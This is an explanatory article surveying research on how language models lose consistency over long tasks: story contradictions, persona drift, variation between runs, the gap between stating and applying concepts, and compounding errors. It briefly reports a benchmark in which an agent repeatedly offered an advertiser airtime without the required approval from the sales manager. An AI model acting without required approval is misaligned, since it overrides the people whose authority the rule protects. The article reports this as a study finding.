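# Consistency Failures in Long Language Model Tasks

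## What consistency over a long task means

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, writing assistants, and the programs that now do office work and software engineering all run on language models. Much of this work is long. A novel runs to hundreds of pages, a conversation can go on for weeks, and a programming job may take thousands of small steps. Each of these is a long-horizon task, meaning it has many steps, turns or pages, and the later ones must be consistent with the earlier ones. Models often fail to maintain this consistency even when they handle each part well.

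The opening pages of a long story might establish that a woman called Nora is shy, is 45, and has lost the only key to her late father's study. In chapter six she gives a boastful toast at a wedding party. In chapter nine she turns 39. In chapter twelve she takes the key from her coat pocket and opens the study door. Each chapter reads well by itself, but nothing in between explains these changes.

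Nora is an invented example, but models do write this way. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces samples from model-written fiction. In one, a student known to the whole school for her shyness stands up and announces that she is the most amazing person in the room. In another, a hospital file describes a patient as Michael Johnson, aged 45, but his identity card then reads Robert Wilson, also aged 45.

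### Contradictions and false statements

A contradiction is a pair of statements or actions in one run that cannot both hold, with no explanation of the change. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first output to last. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal version for stories. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of propositions that are true in a story $f$. A proposition $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error if the rest of the set implies its negation:

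$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e)$$

Let $\phi_e$ be "Nora turns 39 in chapter nine", in a story that gives her age as 45 in chapter one and sets chapter nine later. The rest of the story contradicts $\phi_e$ only if the reader also assumes that people do not get younger, so Ahuja and colleagues extend the definition to include the reader's background beliefs. The formula can also be applied to the opening age, which the birthday in chapter nine contradicts. It therefore shows that the two statements conflict, but not which one is wrong. Li and colleagues treat the earlier text as true by convention.

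Nora's toast is harder to classify as an error than her other two lapses. Shy people do sometimes give speeches, so the toast isn't a logical contradiction. A contradiction in character is usually a matter of how badly an action fits, and scores for it depend more on judgment than scores for ages and keys do.

A factual error is different from an inconsistency. If every chapter placed Nora's house in Lyon, the capital of France, the story would be consistent but wrong about France. Sherlock Holmes never existed, but a story that put him on Baker Street and later moved him without comment would contradict itself. A reader can find factual errors with an encyclopedia, but finding a contradiction requires checking the earlier pages.

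### How a model writes a long text

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Besides what the model learned in training, each calculation can use only the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment, including its own earlier output.

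So the model may have no record of Nora's age except a few tokens from forty pages back, and chapter nine will get her age right only if those tokens influence the output enough. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as narrators of interactive stories. It attributes many failures to the lack of an explicit record, since the model has to reconstruct the state of the story from the transcript every time. This interpretation fits how the models work, but the paper did not isolate the cause by experiment.

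The context usually holds more than the story. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, outside data and the message history as parts of it. In a conversation, each message from the user or the model is a turn. The system prompt is a standing block of instructions that a developer puts before the first turn. It is the usual place to assign a persona, the character a model presents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt in *Do AI Personas Grow?* to give each simulated person a gender, a region of the world and a description of how they behave.

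An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as sending an email or editing a file, the result is added to its context, and it chooses the next action based on that context. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) places agents in a simulated organization for a working day, with mail, chat, a calendar, and other models playing their colleagues.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. This gives it room to go back over earlier pages, but the early evidence on whether that helps with troubles like Nora's was mixed, and it comes from models that are now old. In spring 2025, Ahuja and colleagues asked models to locate plot holes. Raising reasoning effort from low to high moved the score of OpenAI's o1 from 0.65 to 0.64 and that of o3-mini from 0.52 to 0.47. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 0.55 to 0.66 with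 its thinking mode on.

### Drift, and differences between runs

Nora's shyness could also have faded gradually. She chats a little in chapter three and holds a table's attention in chapter five, so the toast in chapter six surprises nobody, even though nothing has happened to change her. No two neighbouring pages contradict each other. This is called drift, a measured change in behaviour away from an assigned or default starting point during a run.

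Measuring drift takes a fixed point of comparison. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compare the tested model's probabilities for the next token at turn $t$, written $q_t$, with those of a reference model that has the original goal in its context, $p_t$:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The reference was GPT-4.1, so the divergence measures distance from GPT-4.1 rather than from correct behaviour. In short conversations with three open models from 2024, it levelled off instead of continuing to climb. Drift therefore does not necessarily keep getting worse, though a few turns are weak evidence about a task as long as writing a novel.

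A written persona seems to help a model stay consistent with the character it started with. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, scored six models on how well they kept a character's knowledge, relationships and traits. With the persona in the context, average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no upward or downward trend. Without the persona, the model had to infer the character from the scenes so far, and it matched the character less well as the transcript grew.

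Variation between runs, where the same task gets a different answer when it starts afresh, is separate from inconsistency within a run. If Nora is 45 throughout one run and 39 throughout another, neither story contradicts itself. Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, two runs from an identical context can differ at a single token, and from then on each continues a different text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) records the first token at which two runs differ.

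This variation matters to anyone who relies on an agent. In one task from Barres and colleagues, the agent is a television programming director who must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, in use in late 2026, followed this rule in one of its three workdays and broke it in the other two. Across the benchmark, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three.

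The vocabulary here is treacherous. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "consistency" for sameness across repeated runs. Their score for outcomes takes the share of runs that succeed on a task, doubles it, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages those squares over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. A model that turned Nora 39 in chapter nine on every single attempt would be flawless by this measure while contradicting itself every time. (The share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, and not from a repeated mistake, has a name of its own: error-incoherence.)

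### When a change is warranted

A change is warranted when something in the run accounts for it. Nora's toast would work as a payoff if, in chapter five, she won a court case that she had to argue herself. The study door would not be a problem if a locksmith cut her a new key, or if the narrator revealed at the end that she had never lost the key and had been lying to her brother. Similarly, an agent that plans to repair one file and then learns from a test that the fault is in another should drop the plan.

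All of these look like errors if you compare only two lines. Ahuja and colleagues tested a program that checked every pair of sentences in a story for a clash. It scored 0.04 on locating plot holes, far below the 0.50 for answering "no error" every time, because sentences that clash in isolation often fit together in context. Language models did better than the program but made similar mistakes, such as taking a character's bluff or false friendliness for a plot hole.

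Reading thousands of long outputs by hand is slow, so most studies use a judge model, a language model that scores or checks another model's output. Li and colleagues built a judge that extracts passages that seem prone to error from a story, compares them in pairs, and records each contradiction as two quotations with their positions and a reason. When they planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the judge found 550 of them, and about 88% of the errors it reported were genuine. Counts from such a judge are therefore better read as estimates. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge cannot distinguish a deliberate surprise from a mistake. As a safeguard, Barres and colleagues require their judge to quote evidence for each verdict, then use ordinary code to look for the quotation in the record of the run.

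Ma and colleagues give the clearest rule for separating explained from unexplained change. One model narrates a story based on a film, a second plays a difficult player, and a third keeps a ledger of established facts. A fact may change only if the narrator's own text brings about the change, and the third model then retires the old fact from the ledger. In the *Alien* story, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge. The narrator put him in a doorway and said he was not on the bridge, which counts as a conflict because the narrator never described him moving there. If the only key is inside a locked room and the player insists on having taken it yesterday, the narrator may not simply agree. Human experts reviewed 100 results for one narrator model and disputed only four of the factual conflicts, all borderline cases about whether a state, or someone's knowledge, had changed.

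A ledger works less well for personality. The scoring guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gives a role-playing model the lowest mark for emotional development when feelings reverse or vanish "without events that justify the change", but this leaves open whether a given event justifies a particular change. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by giving simulated people a standard personality questionnaire before and after events such as promotion, divorce and retirement. To measure the noise, they also gave it twice with no event. In eight models, the answers moved between 1.6 and 9 times as much after an event as they did on a plain retest, so the change was more than noise. Research on humans predicts a direction of change for 27 pairings of an event with a trait. The personas of eleven models, taken together, moved in the expected direction in 14 pairings and in the opposite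 direction in 13. For example, people tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but the simulated retirees became more conscientious.

### Easy parts, hard wholes

A long task can be hard for a model even when each part of it is easy. Checking Nora's birthday against her age in chapter one is easy for anyone who has both lines in front of them. The hard part is knowing which two lines to compare. A story of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs of sentences, and one of 1,000 contains nearly half a million. In Ahuja and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 on stories averaging 731 words, against 0.68 for human readers. On stories averaging 2,703 words it scored 0.35, which is worse than always answering "no error".

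Writing shows the same pattern. GPT-5.2 was the best of the six narrators that Ma and colleagues tested, and after 20 turns 42% of its stories were still free of conflict. That works out to an average chance of just under 96% of getting through each turn without a conflict, which would look excellent in a test of single turns. The difficult player explains some of the failures but not most. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but only 19 of its 100 stories reached the 100-turn limit. In a pilot study, one person narrated the *Iron Man* story, dealt with all 19 of the player's interventions and reached the end without a conflict. This shows that a human can do the task, though one narrator and one film are too few to show how well people do in general.

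Barres and colleagues tested newer models on everyday work chosen to be technically easy. The agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, but only 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people's authority, interests or confidences. We can't attribute the whole gap to inconsistency. An agent that offers airtime too early may have taken the rule into account and then lost track of it, or may never have applied it, and the score is the same in both cases.

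Stories, characters and plans are three things a model may have to keep consistent over a long task. A story has to agree with facts it gave earlier, such as Nora's age. A character has to keep its traits, whether they came from a prompt or from training. A plan consists of steps that an agent has written down but not yet taken. Unlike the other two, a plan may be something the agent has good reason to abandon halfway.

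## Using a concept once and keeping to it throughout

A language model can give a sound definition of shyness and can probably write one line of dialogue for a shy wedding guest. Keeping a character shy for twelve chapters is harder, because the model has to apply the definition wherever it matters, including in scenes where nobody has mentioned her shyness for thirty pages. Stating a concept, applying it once and applying it throughout are separate abilities, and a model can have only the first, or only the first two. Most studies of "understanding" test only some of these abilities.

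### Stating a concept and applying it once

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled in a verse with words that did not rhyme, and recognized this when asked. The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that imitate real settlements.

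The formal definition starts from how people get concepts wrong. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each text in $\mathcal{X}$ as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions that no confused human could answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if

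$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

In other words, it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, and still gets other uses of the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They were then given three kinds of task: deciding whether an example fits the concept, writing a new example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it fits or stops fitting. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would get half the answers right on the first task, so the researchers doubled the share for that task, and a rate of 1 there means the model did no better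 than chance.

The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The classification rate is doubled, so the models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. They failed two in five of the generation and editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating, with a rate of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 0.62. Some generation tasks had detailed conditions, though, such as illustrating two biases while avoiding a third, or constructing a game in which no two payoffs are equal. A model could miss a condition like that while having a decent grasp of the concept.

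In a second test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. A model with a wrong but stable idea of slant rhyme should still agree with its own earlier answer. They call the score incoherence and define it as twice the share of disagreements. (It is unrelated to error-incoherence, which concerns repeated runs.) The score averaged 0.22 over nine models, but ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which disagreed with about a third of its own answers.

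All of these tasks are short, and the models did each one separately. The results show a gap between stating a concept and applying it, but they don't by themselves show that a model applies a concept less well on page forty than on page one. A model that often fails to write a single slant rhyme will presumably struggle with fifty stanzas of them, but a model that writes one perfectly may still stop using them halfway through a long poem.

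### Objections and later evidence

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't use, and that the study didn't measure how often they do. This is a serious problem for a concept defined by what humans could not do. Mancoridis and colleagues give suggestive examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, but they don't give a human error rate. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models did.

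The post also complains that doubling the scores makes them look worse. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the study had not doubled, so its figures for those two tasks make the models look better than they should. It also objects that the examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled them by majority vote, but whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is still more debatable than whether two words rhyme.

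*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that no person who could define the rhyme scheme would misapply it in this way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed too, and found that people and models made similar mistakes. This makes human and machine errors look less distinct, but the problems don't compare defining a concept with applying it, so they don't settle whether the claim is true.

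Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin tests on the models in use in late 2026. In the original study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 agreed with its own examples more often than DeepSeek-V3 did and was somewhat better at classifying, but it was worse at editing, with a potemkin rate of 0.52 compared with 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.

Later work with other tests found similar gaps. *CORE* (2025) asked models to describe the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had failed, and most of the descriptions were accurate. Models can also be unreliable with definitions, at least when they have to check them instead of producing them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with planted errors, and 69 of the errors were missed by every model. In one case, the definition lacked a necessary phrase, and a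 reasoning model supplied the missing idea itself and accepted the definition as correct.

### Keeping to a choice that nothing records

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the third ability in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, using a guessing game like Twenty Questions. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions to find out which. The first model only has to keep to a choice it hasn't written down, and the game involves no difficult concept.

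After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model there which item it had chosen. The main game continued without the question or the answer, so these earlier answers were never in the model's context. The drift rate is the number of times the named item changed, divided by the number of turns. Luo and colleagues first presented the results at a workshop in 2025.

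| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

Most of the models changed their answer at least once in every game, and no reported figure was below 94% of games. But most of them changed it from one turn to the next much less often than chance would predict. A model that picked afresh from ten candidates each turn would change its answer about nine times in ten at first, and less often as the questions ruled candidates out. So most of the models favoured some items over others, but not strongly enough to keep to one. The figures suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different item after every turn.

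This happens because a model told to pick a number silently produces no new text. A person would remember the number, but the model's later calculations can use only the list, the instructions, and the questions and answers so far. Suppose the model has said that its number is odd and above 60, and only 63, 77 and 95 on the list fit. The text gives no reason to prefer one of them. The next question alters the context and can change the number the model would name from 63 to 77.

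Random token choice doesn't explain this, because Luo and colleagues set the randomness to zero wherever they could. They couldn't do so for some of the reasoning versions, so those rates may include some chance variation. The task is possible even without a record of the earlier choice, since a model that always took the first item on the list would give the same answer every time. A reasoning model could also write its choice into its thinking, but that only helps if the software keeps the thinking in the context for later turns.

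A model can switch concepts without contradicting anything it has said. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model that moves from an Arctic bear to a panda while giving only answers that are true of both. In the number game, a judge model found no contradictions in any of GPT-4o's games, although GPT-4o had changed its number in all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself openly in 81% of its games. A similar switch could happen when a model writes a mystery. If it has not written down who took Nora's key, the culprit may change from chapter to chapter without the text contradicting itself.

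Luo and colleagues treat each answer as a reading of the model's internal belief, but the model may not have chosen anything until it was asked. Models could still have stable beliefs of other kinds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred beliefs from models' answers to varied prompts and found them useful for predicting what highly capable models did. Luo and colleagues also write that the shifting stops when the chosen item is in the context, as the explanation above predicts, but their results tables don't include that condition.

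Training can help a model keep to its choice. A version of Qwen-2.5-14B trained to stay close to its first answer had a drift rate of 14% instead of 37% in the number game. But it still contradicted itself in every game, so keeping to a number and answering questions consistently with it seem to be partly separate skills.

### Describing a character and playing one

An assigned persona is easier to keep in one respect, because its description stays in the context throughout. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough to keep the persona stable. The study gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and had each one talk about its working day with a neutral partner. At three points in the 18-turn conversation, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself.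 Three judge models that had not seen the persona rated the conversation on the matching observer questionnaire. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

For the high-ADHD persona, self-ratings went from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The models could still describe the character when asked, but showed less of it. Five psychologists rated 20 separate texts from the study without knowing the personas, and their scores agreed closely with the judges', so the judges seem able to recognize the symptoms.

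A larger study replaced the free conversation with a fixed script in half of the cases. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, play students over nine turns. Observers' ratings of the high-ADHD student fell by 4.0 points in free conversation, but by only 0.1 with scripted questions about lectures, group work and homework. The self-ratings hardly changed in either condition.

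This is partly a case of a model that can state its character but doesn't apply it throughout, though the self-ratings are weaker evidence of that than they seem. Models told only that they were students rated themselves at 18.2, almost the same as the 18.0 from models with the moderate-ADHD persona. Observers clearly distinguished the two, scoring the students at 4.4 and the moderate persona at 16.6. A stable self-rating in the middle of the scale may therefore have little to do with the persona. The high persona's self-rating of about 30 is more informative, since models don't give that answer by default.

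The fall in the observers' ratings could also come from a change of topic, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out. A conversation that starts with a boring lecture may move on to weekend plans, where there is less occasion to mention losing track of the teacher, and observers can only rate what comes up. A real student with ADHD might also get lower ratings later in such a conversation without being inconsistent.

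### A missing concept or a missing cue

When a model can state a concept but fails to apply it, it may lack part of the concept, or it may have the concept but not use it until something in the context calls for it. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better reminder can't supply missing knowledge, and more training on what shyness means won't do much for a model that already writes shy people well on request.

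The potemkin results are evidence of a missing concept, at least in those models. A classification question names the concept and asks whether an example fits it. It is hard to imagine a stronger cue, yet the models still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. GPT-4o, by contrast, could tell afterwards that the words in its verse didn't rhyme, so it had enough of the concept to catch the mistake but did not apply it while writing.

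Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested the two explanations against each other, using questions about what people in short stories believe and do. Suppose Nora moves her father's letters out of his desk while her brother is away. A belief question would ask whether her brother knows they have moved, and a behaviour question would ask whether he will look in the desk when he comes home. Llama-3.1-8B answered the belief questions correctly 99.4% of the time, but the behaviour questions only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the model was leaning towards the wrong one, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do.

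A reminder of the person's state of mind raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Such a large gain from one cue is hard to explain if the model had no idea how beliefs lead to actions, though the model was still only 13 points above guessing. Saxena and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, since the help may have supplied some, and that the remaining errors don't prove it could never do better. They tested only three models, all small and open, and other kinds of help had uneven effects. Giving Llama solved examples improved its predictions of behaviour to 66.0% but worsened its judgments of whether the behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%.

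Evidence from other tasks also points to a mixture. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language test, contains questions that require the same knowledge but take increasing work to apply it. Models given this knowledge still scored between 62.7% and 94.3% on the hardest level. Adding statements about how to apply it raised all eight models' scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points. In the study of software terms, some models noted the flaw in a definition in their reasoning but then accepted the definition anyway.

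A missing cue more plausibly explains why Nora's shyness gets lost in long tasks. Shyness is a simple concept, and the models in the ADHD studies could express their personas well when the script included questions about the right situations. However, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that repeating the persona during the conversation slowed its decline in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but did not stop it. Personality is also an awkward test of consistency, because there is often no definite point at which a shy or distracted person has to show the trait. A cleaner experiment would require, at every turn, a step so easy that no one could doubt the model understands it, such as adding a number to a running sum.

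## How errors accumulate over many steps

A model that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will look almost perfect on a test of single steps, but it has only an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without a mistake.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Step accuracy, written $p$, is the share of single steps that a model does correctly, whatever happened before them. The simplest calculation assumes that $p$ stays constant, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Two steps then both succeed with probability $p \times p$, and a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability

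$$P(\text{no error in } t \text{ steps}) = p^t$$

The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level $s$, usually 50%. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, and therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
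| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon about ten times as long. On a single-step test, that improvement could be a rise from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is less than a tenth of a point and easy to dismiss as noise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes how tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

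The last column shows that if 99% of runs must be free of errors, even the best model in the table is reliable enough for only 100 steps.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, used the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI* (2023) to argue that language models are "doomed". He pictured the correct answers as a small tree inside the much larger tree of all possible token sequences. Each new token has some probability $e$ of leaving the small tree, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In his slides, he called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

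If each token counts as a step, the formula implies that at an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would contain an error by the 69th token, which is two or three sentences in. For a novel of 100,000 tokens to have an even chance of being free of errors, the rate would have to be about seven in a million.

The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), but still held that the drift away from correct answers is exponential.

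The assumption that a model cannot recover from an error is the easiest to dispute. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it. The chance of being wrong then rises before falling, which is impossible under the formula $(1-e)^n$.

Miranda proposes an alternative in which a model is either on track or off it. Let $e$ be the chance per step of leaving the track and $r$ the chance per step of getting back. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so the share of time on track, $a$, satisfies $ae = (1-a)r$, which gives

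$$a = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

When $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, the model is on track 91% of the time, however long the task gets. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results.

Recovering from an error helps more in some tasks than in others. A model can fix a mistake in a program before anyone runs it. But if a novel gives Nora's age as 39 in chapter nine and correctly as 45 in chapter ten, the book still contains a contradiction unless the model goes back and edits chapter nine. For a text that nobody revises, the relevant measure is still the probability of making no errors at all, which can only fall as the text gets longer.

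The same discussion contains a more careful version of LeCun's worry. A model trained on finished, correct text sees few examples of recovering from a mistake, so it should recover well only where its training data shows recoveries. Grammar might then stay correct indefinitely, because the internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct sentences. Scientific papers should be harder, because their authors leave out the false starts. One contributor describes a chess game in which GPT-4 made 24 legal moves and then proposed three impossible ways to capture a rook, because it had lost track of its own pieces.

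### Are errors constant and independent?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the other two assumptions. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key ones, with their own higher error rate, the chance of a correct text becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

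Concentrating errors on a few key tokens does not by itself make a long text more likely to be correct. A text of 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.1% on each has a 37% chance of being correct. If the same expected number of errors falls on just 90 key tokens, their error rate is 1.1% and the chance is still 37%. The optimistic view of long texts also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. That may be true of an essay that makes one argument, but it is less plausible for a novel, where each new chapter brings new chances to get a character's age wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues present their work as a synthesis of earlier studies and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the formula on one benchmark.

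If errors cluster, more runs avoid them entirely than if errors occurred independently at the same average rate. But one error can also cause others. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks with one right answer, errors built up faster than the simple formula for independent errors predicts. The paper models this as errors at different positions influencing each other. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable quantities, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on most of the tasks they tried. If they are right, accumulated noise can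 make a model fail at a long, repetitive task even when it can reason about the task well.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task that involves only execution, meaning carrying out steps that someone else has chosen. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The model needs no planning or outside knowledge because the user chooses the words and the dictionary gives their numbers.

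In one experiment, two families of open models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning that more than half of its runs already contained an error.

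With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the model would have lasted 69 turns. Its actual horizon of 15 turns implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, and since the first turn was nearly perfect, later turns must have been worse. The researchers also measured this decline directly, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. An early slip therefore ruins the run but doesn't lower the measured accuracy of later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell, so the models were making new mistakes more often as they went on.

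The models stayed near perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. The full task, which combined lookup with a running total, was harder still. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while also doing something else.

A later experiment shows how much the size of the step matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models of the same sizes keep a written counter that went up by one at each step, and the counter stayed correct where the running sum had failed. The two results are compatible, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. The paper contrasts its counter with a study by Pai and Xian, in which models had to carry a written state through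 196 dependent tool calls and lost track of the round number, which was only implicit. This resembles the guessing game of Luo and colleagues, in which models failed to keep to a number they had never written down.

### Planted errors and self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall over a run because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. Both happen together in an ordinary run. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with replies in the same format, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

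When every reply planted in the model's context was correct, accuracy still fell after the first turn, so length must have caused the drop. When the length was held at 100 turns, accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies rose, so the errors themselves must have caused that drop. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier errors in its context.

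Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy, too, fell as the history contained more errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors make later ones more likely because of an otherwise useful ability. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt because they learned in training to continue the pattern in front of them. When a transcript is full of wrong totals, continuing the pattern means producing another wrong total.

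The effect extends beyond sums to long-form answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the correctness of what models had already written, which strongly affected the accuracy of what they wrote next. Accuracy also fell as answers grew longer, even when the share of correct statements in the earlier text stayed the same.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) looked at whether confidence protects a model by comparing how often it solved each problem from a clean start and after two wrong answers of its own. The two rates were almost unrelated for GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so problems these models found easy tended to remain the easier ones. The correlations don't measure how much performance fell after the wrong answers.

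A model may repeat a mistake even after seeing that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that used software tools and received an error message after a failed call. All six became more likely to write exactly the same call again. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, they repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference. Some of the models could use error messages, but the earlier text had a much stronger influence.

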